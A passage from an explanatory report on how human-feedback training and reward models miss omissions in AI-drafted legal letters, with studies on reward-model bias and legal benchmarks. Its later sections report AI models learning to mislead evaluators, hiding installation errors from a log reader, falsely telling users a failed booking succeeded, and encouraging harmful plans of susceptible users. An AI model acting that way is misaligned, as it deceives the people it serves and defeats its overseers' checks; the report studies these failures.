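Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum by its own small amount. Enough of this slack would make any ranking possible, so they compute the least slack that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. The slack is specific to each answer and cannot be used to score new ones, so they also developed a method that penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual raters, the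 resulting weights violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, a modest improvement.

### Length, lists and familiar phrasing

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real reward models rely on five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

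The reward models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The rate was only about 15% for lists, which people also liked, but for jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, worse than chance.

The reward models' training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that treats these features as signs of quality will therefore be right slightly more often than not on its training data. On the rewritten pairs, where the features no longer came with better content, they correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A letter full of legal-sounding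 phrases might score well for the same reason, even if it lacks the statement that gives it legal effect.

Familiar wording can have a similar advantage. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that partly attributes the narrowing of models' prose after post-training to "typicality bias", the tendency of human preference data to favour familiar text. This does little harm in most letters, but where a statute prescribes exact words, those words may be stilted and unusual, and a smoother paraphrase could be rated higher.

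The preferred length varies between studies. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that human raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset tended to choose the longer answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually agreed with the raters when they chose the longer answer, but often still picked it when the rater had chosen the shorter one. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 14 open models they tested favoured short answers. They used a common method that scores an answer by adding up the logarithms of its words' probabilities. Each extra word adds a negative number, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.

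A habit of writing briefly can lead a model to omit a required statement, and a habit of writing at length can push a court form over its word limit. The right length also varies within a single field. Franzone and colleagues point out that in law, a correct refusal to answer is often shorter than an unsupported answer, but a complete answer may be longer than an incomplete one. Reversing a length bias would therefore move the errors from one kind of legal task to another.

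### How well reward models judge legal work

General tests of reward models can miss these weaknesses. *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, covers factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. It has no separate category for legal drafting, so a reward model could score well on it and still rate legal letters badly.

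Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LegalRewardBench*, a test drawn mostly from Chinese legal tasks. About 30 models wrote answers, and annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task. The researchers scored the answers automatically, paired better ones with worse ones, and kept only the 1,331 pairs on which a human checker agreed with the automatic result. Of these, 124 concern drafting documents such as indictments and defence pleadings. A model that guessed which answer in each pair was better would get 50% right.

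| Model | Type | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | general | 86.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | general | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | general | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | trained as a reward model | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| InternLM2 1.8B Reward | trained as a reward model | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| LegalOne 8B | trained for law | 74.7% | 54.8% |

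Most of the dedicated reward models did worse than the strong general models, which were only prompted to judge the pairs. The InternLM2 reward model did no better than chance on drafting. Legal training did not ensure good judgment either, since LegalOne got 83.5% right on legal knowledge questions but barely beat chance on drafting. With only 124 drafting pairs, each drafting score is uncertain by at least 7 points in either direction, so small gaps mean little.

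The errors affect the answers users would get. Huang and colleagues had a small model write four answers to each of 100 legal questions and let different reward models pick the best one. A single answer taken without selection scored 51.0 on average. Answers picked by Claude Opus 4.5, the best selector, averaged 54.3, while those picked by an older Skywork reward model averaged 50.9.

### Larger models and specialised data

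Habits learned from common requests need not carry over to rare tasks. In the HH-RLHF experiments described earlier, reward models learned to use the prompt to decide whether to score an answer by helpfulness or harmlessness, and larger models may do the same for finer distinctions. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on legal drafting rose with every increase in size, from 56% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that greater size does not easily improve judgments of writing, and the newer Qwen3.5 397B's score of only 66% supports their conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested but no longer Anthropic's newest, still picked the worse document about one time in six.

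Specialised training data can also help a great deal. Franzone and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B to judge answers based on supplied legal passages, including cases where the passages were insufficient and the right response was to decline. Before training, it chose the better answer 59.3% of the time. Training on 940 legal pairs raised this only to 61.9%, because the better answer could often be identified by its length. The researchers then rewrote refusals and faulty answers to match good answers more closely in length and structure. This raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general examples of answers based on supplied passages raised it to 84.9%.

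Some of the improvement carried over to another legal system. The legal pairs came from criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, but the best-trained version of the model also improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about American housing statutes. Before training, the model answered "yes" to almost everything, so it got every question right where the answer was "yes" but only 0.3% where the answer was "no". After training, it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. On American bar exam questions, it gained only 4.3 points, well within the margin of error.

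Huang and colleagues had less success with far more data. They trained two small models on about 39,000 legal pairs, using two methods for each. One model gained 5 to 7 points, while the other gained 3 with one method and lost almost 3 with the other. Most of the pairs came from judicial exams, which may teach little about drafting. Because the two studies cover different tasks, comparing them cannot establish why their results differ. Still, Franzone's results suggest that specialised data help most when surface features no longer reveal the right answer. Franzone and colleagues used language models instead of lawyers to label their pairs, and they did not test whether a better judge leads to better legal writing.

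### From judging to writing

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges text. Tests of reward models and judges are therefore not enough to show whether a finished assistant adapts its writing to the task.

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after receiving expert feedback. The researchers gave three commercial models the original drafts and the same feedback, with instructions ranging from general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

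The models changed the essays far more than the students did. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' edits also shifted the essays in the same direction, making them more formal and impersonal. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The experts' feedback may have prompted some changes of content, but the students received the same feedback.

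In a second experiment, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the researchers gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the 27 people who relied heavily on the model than among those who had no access. These 27 chose how much to use it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

Neither experiment shows that reward training caused the changes, because the researchers tested only finished commercial models and not versions from before post-training. The essays do show that a clear instruction in the prompt does not always suppress a general writing habit. In a legal letter, a similar edit could turn a firm demand into a conditional one. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without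 the model.

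## Why approval does not record what was left out

The heavy users in the essay experiment noticed that the text sounded less like them but were still satisfied. A tenant whose letter lacks a required statement does not notice the omission, so her thumbs-up looks the same as one from a tenant who received a valid letter.

Disagreement between users shows up in the data. In the earlier example, 10% of users needed the complete letter and knew it, and their votes raised its share of comparisons from 27% to 34%. The short letter still won, but another voting rule could have given those users' votes more weight, and a method that looks for disagreement might have found them. Suppose instead that every user needs the complete letter and none knows it. The complete letter then gets 27% of the votes, the same share as if nobody needed it. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and Nash learning all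 pick the short letter. No other rule could do better, because the two situations produce identical votes.

### Why people miss the gap

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written medical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that language models checking such notes miss far more omissions than false statements. Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text to point at. A pairwise comparison can help a human rater, because the missing statement may appear in the other letter, but the rater must then decide whether the extra paragraph is legally required or padding. A rater hired to judge general helpfulness is unlikely to know the notice rules of a particular jurisdiction, and many users ask for a letter because they don't know them either.

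The harm also comes weeks after the rating. To correct the rating, the user would have to trace the failure to the missing statement, find the old conversation and change her thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, list short-sightedness and limited knowledge among the reasons user feedback can reward bad answers. They add that current reinforcement learning maximises only short-term outcomes, so training cannot take the later harm into account.

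### How many raters have to notice

In practice some raters do notice. Suppose a developer collects comparisons on legal letters alone, so that common requests cannot drown them out, and every rater would want the complete letter if they knew the law. Raters who notice the gap choose the complete letter 95% of the time. The others judge on style and choose it 27% of the time, as before. If a share $n$ of raters notices, the complete letter wins this share of comparisons:

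$$0.95\,n + 0.27\,(1-n)$$

This exceeds one half only when $n > 0.23/0.68$, or about 34%. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example: the starting model writes each letter half the time, and training has a tilt strength of $\beta = 5$.

| Raters who notice the gap | Comparisons won by the complete letter | Complete letters after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 0.7% |
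| 10% | 34% | 3% |
| 20% | 41% | 13% |
| 30% | 47% | 37% |
| 40% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% |

Collecting more comparisons does not move the threshold. If 20% of raters notice the omission, the complete letter wins about 41% of comparisons in the long run. It has roughly a 2% chance of winning a majority of 100 comparisons by luck, and effectively no chance of winning a majority of a million. Keeping only the majority verdict of each panel of raters does not move the threshold either, but below the threshold it makes the complete letter win less often. With 20% of raters noticing, panels of three pick the complete letter 36% of the time.

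The threshold depends mostly on the choices of raters who do not notice the omission. If they had no preference between the letters, any share of raters noticing would be enough. If they always chose the short letter, 53% of raters would have to notice. If the raters who notice chose the complete letter every time, the threshold would fall only from 34% to 32%. The 95% and 27% are assumptions, so 34% is an illustration, not an estimate for real letters. It also ignores what a reward model has learned from common requests. If that favours short letters, more raters would have to notice.

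### What training learns from a mistaken evaluator

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. Siththaranjan and colleagues had studied a different problem, in which the learning method lacks information about the raters.

Let $s$ stand for everything that happened, $G(s)$ for its true value to the evaluator, and $o$ for what the evaluator observes. The evaluator holds a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each thing that might have happened, and values the observation at its expected worth:

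$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

The evaluator then chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\hat{G}$ in place of the true value. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the policy to maximise $\hat{G}$, which is how good its work looks to the evaluator.

Their examples concern software, but the formula allows any belief, including a mistaken one, so it also fits a letter that the reader can see in full but whose legal effect she misjudges. Say that legal validity is worth 10 units to her and brevity is worth 1, and that she gives both letters a 90% chance of being valid:

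| Letter | True value | Value as the reader sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Short and void | 1 | 10 |
| Complete and valid | 10 | 9 |

The short letter looks better to the rater by 1 unit, so she picks the complete one 27% of the time, like the raters above who do not notice the gap. Even without knowing the statute, she would be indifferent if she thought the short letter 10 percentage points less likely to be valid than the complete one, and at 39 points she would choose the complete letter 95% of the time. Warning raters that such letters often need prescribed wording might therefore improve ratings, if one of the two letters contains that wording.

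Lang and colleagues describe two ways such training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than a truly optimal one, and the evaluator overestimates it more. The short letter is an example, because the reader overrates it by 9 units and does not overrate the complete letter. In overjustification, the policy gives up some true value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. Their main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur if RLHF under these conditions settles on a policy that is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy would not have looked best.

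In an example of each failure, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough of a silent log, a failed installation with hidden errors looks better than one with visible errors, so training favours hiding them. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of silence, training favours a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. In a letter, suspicion alone could likewise replace an omission with padding, such as a page of legal references that reassures a sceptical reader but adds nothing to the letter's effect.

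Knowing what evaluators believe would help only partly. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of those beliefs can leave some of what people value undetermined. If a change in the values averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation, the evaluator's choices stay the same. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it three times. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck. They also specified the simulated evaluator's beliefs themselves, which a company could not do for its users.

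### Experiments with imperfect feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to show such an effect with real evaluators, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and one to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to general user preferences and one to judgments of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

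The researchers then had people judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes per answer, and for the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Approval rose, but correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

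| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found that the set-up probably caused much of this. They report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models saw no passage, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. With the original set-up, the three had reproduced the sign of gaming, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. It disappeared when they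 reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy no longer fell but stayed near chance.

They reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, so they have not shown that the other results are wrong. Still, the original percentages are a poor guide to ordinary training, in which developers would try to give both models the material they need. The rerun suggests that the results depend heavily on that material. In the tenant's case the statute takes the place of the passage, and a rater who does not know it can judge the letter only by whether it sounds right. One important difference is that the model in the original experiment could not read most of the passage either, whereas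 a current model may know the statute and include the required statement without being rewarded for it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid annotators from users, and accept that feedback from users has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed products. Carroll had also worked with Williams on the experiments that tested user feedback directly. In those experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Llama 3 8B also produced the ratings in three of the four types of conversation, and GPT-4o mini produced them in the fourth.

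In one type of conversation, the user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to respond badly when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or kept asking for details as though nothing had failed. In another type, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave them a good experience if they went ahead, which could raise their later ratings, so training rewarded the model for leaving out the negative consequences, and it learned to do so.

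Williams and colleagues also varied the share of susceptible users. In therapy-like conversations, they gave some users profiles that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and made these users reward encouragement of harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while it gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The researchers point out that this makes the behaviour harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no significant worsening. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on safety tests but reduced the harm only slightly. Filtering out bad conversations with an LLM judge worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

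These results show what training can do under conditions the researchers chose because they expected problems. The users were simulated, and their profiles made the susceptible ones fairly easy to recognise. Real users may give weaker clues, and developers combine thumbs ratings with other rewards.

If the same mechanism worked on letters, the people best able to report a faulty letter would seldom receive one. Housing lawyers' requests often reveal legal knowledge, and tenants' requests often reveal a lack of it, so the noticing threshold would apply to each recognisable group separately. If nearly all the lawyers notice a gap but only 5% of tenants do, training favours complete letters for lawyers and short ones for tenants, who prefer the complete letter in only 30% of their comparisons. No experiment here tested this with omissions from legal documents.

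### How often people notice

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives some evidence on how real users check a model's work. Anthropic used an automated tool to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations of several exchanges with Claude, all from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced a document, a program or other finished work. Users in these conversations gave more direction than other users did. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning.

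Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also offers more innocent explanations. Users may test a program or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat, and some work, such as designing an interface, may depend less on factual precision. Identifying missing context is also a broader behaviour than spotting an absent sentence. The figures therefore show fewer visible checks where a tenant would need them most, but not how many omissions go unnoticed. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tendency among people assigned to evaluate answers. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass.

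Planted errors give a more direct measure, because the researchers know what is wrong with each text. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the physicians could edit every draft before sending it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the fault, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. A company that collected only these opinions would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

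Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This counts against the idea that people are always worse at noticing what is missing. A plausible reason is that physicians, unlike a tenant, know what a reply should contain, so a missing warning can stand out to them as much as a wrong dose.

A quarter to a third is also just below the 34% threshold in the letter example. This is a coincidence, since editing a draft differs from choosing between two letters, and four faulty drafts are too few to measure the rate precisely. The study still suggests that hiring experts may not be enough if they work quickly through plausible drafts. Fox and colleagues collected higher rates from other tasks. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists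 found between 42% and 92% of missing words, with a mean of 61.8%, though a missing word often leaves a visibly broken sentence. If raters of legal letters had the statute beside them and noticed half of the gaps, the model in the example would write the complete letter 90% of the time.

### What feedback adds once someone notices

A user who spots an omission can also say what is missing, which is far more informative than a vote. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much such feedback helps. The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways, one of which was to remove a crucial detail and hide the gap. In their example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database loses the condition "inactive", so it deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash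 and the smaller Qwen3 8B then each tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without simulated user feedback about the fault. The researchers also took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations.

| Model revising the answer | Source of feedback | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | simulated | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | simulated | 42.7% | 77.9% |
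| Gemini 3 Flash | real users | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | real users | 26% | 53% |

The figures for simulated feedback average over all four kinds of damage. The stronger model fixed most of the faults without feedback, which suggests that models leave out many things they are able to include, and that a request to revise may be enough to restore them. Feedback still helped both models, especially the weaker one. The figures for real users are less reliable because the automatic judgments of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human judgments.

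The experiment starts from faults that somebody has already described, so it shows the value of noticing faults but not how often people notice them. It cannot help with an invisible failure, in which the user gives no sign that anything went wrong. Real feedback also mixes faults with personal preferences. A model classified only 47.9% of the comments as applying to everyone who made the same request. The rest included a remark that a pasta recipe should have been vegan, which the user had not mentioned at first.

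The effect of a complaint therefore depends on how the company uses it. If one tenant in a thousand writes that her notice lacked a required statement, her comment barely changes an average of ratings, but an engineer who reads it and checks the statute could correct the notice for everyone. An automatic comparison could still reject the correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the successful one in 54.6% of the simulated cases but only 34% of the real ones.

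## What AI-drafted legal letters leave out

A legal letter can depend on a prescribed sentence, a correct date, an enclosure or proof of delivery, and good prose does not make up for leaving one out. A user's complaint can help correct an answer, but the first person to notice an omission in a legal letter may be the opponent's lawyer, who can use it to defeat the case.

### The Massachusetts notice to quit

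In Massachusetts, a landlord who wants to evict a tenant for unpaid rent begins with a written notice to quit. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 12*, part of the state's landlord and tenant law, lets a landlord end a tenancy at will (one with no fixed term) on fourteen days' notice. The notice must contain a prescribed sentence about the tenant's right to stop the process. Tenants who have had no such notice in the past twelve months can keep the tenancy if, within ten days, they pay all the rent due.

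Massachusetts General Court's *Section 31* also requires the landlord to send an official form with the notice, and the state's instructions to landlords, *Compliance with Notice to Quit Requirements* (2023), specify that the tenant must get both at the same time. In the current version, *Form to Accompany Residential Notice to Quit* (2026), the landlord states whether the two sides have agreed on how to repay the rent and attaches any written agreement. The form lists rental assistance of up to $7,000, the court orders that affect eviction cases, and a federal rule that may give some tenants 30 days' notice before the landlord files a claim. It also states in capital letters that the notice is not an eviction and that only a court order can force the tenant to leave.

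The consequences of an omission vary:

| Requirement | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Fourteen days' notice | The notice is too short to end the tenancy |
| The prescribed sentence about paying within ten days | The notice stays valid, but the tenant can pay until the day their answer is due in the court case |
| The official form, with proof of delivery | The court may not accept the case |

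A reader could not work out these consequences from the notice itself. The missing form is the worse defect, because it blocks the case even if every word of the notice is right. The missing sentence might look worse because it belongs in the notice, but it only gives the tenant more time. *Now Updated*, from the landlords' association MassLandlords, goes further. It warns that leaving out the form invalidates the notice, and it calls serving one's own notice "an expert maneuver".

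A chatbot cannot enclose the form, so it has to add an instruction outside the letter to download the current version and attach it. A model that tends to be brief may leave that instruction out. The form's main statement, that tenants need not leave yet, also works against what the landlord wants. A landlord who didn't know the law and compared two sets of papers might prefer the set without the form. Tuning for approval could then penalise the required text, which is worse than failing to reward it.

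In *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, Rau quotes Peter Shapiro, a mediator at the housing nonprofit Just a Start, who says he regularly sees landlords with ChatGPT notices that often lack information the law requires. He says many of them type a basic prompt such as "eviction notice". As an example of a faulty notice, Rau describes one that a landlord serves in the middle of the month and that gives the tenant 30 days to leave. Tenants' legal aid workers use checklists to look for such errors, and a judge may make the landlord start again.

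This is one practitioner's account, and Rau gives no count of faulty notices. A mediator mostly meets people already in a dispute, so he may see an unusually high share of bad notices. The article also doesn't compare AI-drafted notices with those landlords write without AI. MassLandlords published the article, which ends by recommending the association's own forms, free to members, and Shapiro also advises callers to its helpline. His account is good evidence that chatbots produce defective notices, but not of how often they do.

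### People who draft without a lawyer

Larger studies cover federal lawsuits, where people without lawyers increasingly write their own court papers. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases involved a self-represented party in fiscal 2025. That share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. The share rose 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions in the same 89 districts, or 5.7 after adjusting for an earlier upward trend. The increase was especially large in several types of case that require a lot of drafting.

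Some of these people evidently use AI to write. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the researchers Levy and Shah ran 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year since 2019, through an AI-text detector. It flagged 0.1% of those from 2019 to 2022, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, wrongly flag non-native speakers of English more often, and miss most paraphrased AI text. But this detector flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

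Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, used a different detection method and flagged 13.9% of recent self-represented complaints that did not use a standard form. The flagged complaints contained more citations than the others, yet courts dismissed them more often and at earlier stages. Cohen-Sasson describes this as a gap between "legal formality and legal efficacy". The dismissals do not show that AI made the complaints worse. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, cheaper drafting brings in people who would otherwise not have sued, and their claims may be weaker. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* also cites conflicting research on outcomes, with some studies finding little effect and others finding earlier and more frequent dismissals.

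Sometimes no document could have helped. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a disability claim that Graciela Dela Torre had settled. Her lawyer reminded her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. According to the insurer, she asked ChatGPT whether he had "gaslit" her, ChatGPT agreed, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings. If the allegations are true, the important omission was in the advice, because ChatGPT should have told her that the release still applied, however unwelcome that was.

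### A tool that asks questions before it drafts

A prompt like "eviction notice" leaves out, among other things, the facts of the case and the law that applies. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *A prototype report on an AI-Powered Drafting of Reasonable Accommodation Demand Letters* (2025) describes a chatbot that gathers both before it writes. Stanford students built it with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a Californian nonprofit that helps tenants with disabilities ask landlords for exceptions to their rules, such as permission to keep a service dog in a building that bans pets. The society estimates that 15,000 calls a year never reach its staff. Some tenants who do get through receive a template and write the letter themselves, with mixed results.

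In the planned workflow, a staff member first checks that the client is eligible, and the chatbot then interviews them. It asks for:

- the client's name and address
- the disability and the accommodation they need
- the landlord's details
- any earlier requests to the landlord or notices from them

In simulated interviews, this took 10 to 15 minutes. The students gave the model a letter template, redacted letters from the society's files and federal guidance on accommodations. They also quoted the relevant requirements of the federal Fair Housing Act and California's equivalent, so the model did not have to rely on its memory of the law.

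An attorney would then receive the draft with a summary or transcript of the interview, check the facts, law and tone, and make any changes. No letter would go out without the attorney's approval. The students also specified that a complete letter had to name the accommodation, connect it to the disability and cite the legal right to it, and might also need to mention supporting verification.

The society's attorneys judged the drafts about 80–90% ready to send. They said, for example, that a letter should also have offered a doctor's note. Earlier versions had sometimes left out the date or the landlord's address, and some interviews had ended without a letter. The students largely fixed these faults with a template, more explicit instructions and a tool that looked up the date. The final version still occasionally repeated questions or failed to understand an unusual reply.

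The evaluation was informal. People played the clients, and Stanford Legal Design Lab does not say how many letters the attorneys reviewed or compare them with letters from a bare prompt. A draft that is 80–90% ready saves time for an attorney who can supply the rest, but a landlord working alone would not know whether the missing part was a courtesy or a form the court requires before it will take the case.

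### How complete AI drafts are

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, tested contract drafting on a much larger scale. Four small, inexpensive models wrote 22 types of clause, including confidentiality, liability, termination and dispute resolution. The prompts covered contracts with businesses, consumers and governments, and each targeted one of 34 possible failures. Three language models then scored each clause on nine dimensions, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to lead to litigation). The completeness dimension covers required exceptions, notice procedures and remedies.

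A clause's overall rating was its worst (highest) score on any dimension. If a clause scored 1 on eight dimensions and 4 on completeness, its average would be 1.3, but its overall rating would be 4. This suits legal drafting, where good style cannot make up for a missing exception.

| Model | Ready to use (level 1) | Seriously defective (levels 4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
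| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Of the 8,869 clauses in the overall results, 23.9% were ready to use and 36.3% were at level 3, ambiguous or risky. Consumer contract clauses had the highest share of serious defects. One dispute clause provided only that the parties would resolve disputes "appropriately", without naming a governing law, a court or a procedure. Another clause capped the provider's liability but left out the usual exceptions for fraud and breaches of confidentiality.

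However, the models did worst on stability when prompts varied, regulatory compliance, risk allocation and clarity, not on completeness. They did best on fitting the scenario, internal consistency and formal drafting style. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2.44 on both completeness and clarity, slightly better than its 2.53 on compliance. A missing exception can also count against a clause on compliance or risk, so the dimension scores do not give an exact count of omissions.

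These percentages do not measure how often ordinary users would get a bad clause, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke failures. The clauses were not tied to any one legal system, which makes their validity harder to judge. Language models did most of the scoring, and humans reviewed about 10% of the outputs. One of the scoring models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also being tested.

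*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows the risk of relying on such judges. It tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment on an unseen case, with help from an automated legal research system. The official jury gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik, a smaller Polish model. The pass mark was 50. GPT-4o gave the same judgments 88, 90 and 85.

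The jury reported that the judgments at first seemed formally correct and legally valid, and that GPT-4.1's in particular looked almost like a professional's work. On closer reading, the jury found faulty reasoning and laws that were irrelevant or did not exist. Claude's judgment had no signatures, date or place of issue, and Bielik's had no complete header. The jury gave all three models zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o had given each of them 28 points out of 30. Specialists in procurement law needed a second look to find these faults, so a landlord who reads a notice once before posting it is unlikely to catch similar ones.

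These were 2025 models, and newer ones draft better. The most demanding current test is a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, in which an AI agent reads a set of documents and produces a piece of legal work. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,251 matters, with a median of 57 criteria each. The strongest agent in the paper's baseline comparison met every criterion on 11.8% of matters. In an October 2026 evaluation by the testing company Vals AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the leading model met every criterion on about a quarter of tasks. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes its own legal benchmarks but did not produce this one.

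A model can get most details right and still have a low pass rate. If it met each of 57 criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them on only 18% of matters. At 99%, it would meet all of them on 56%. This test is stricter than legal validity, because many of the criteria concern quality and failing them would not make a document void. A short notice with five essential requirements is easier, but a model that met each requirement 97% of the time would still produce a defective notice about one time in seven.

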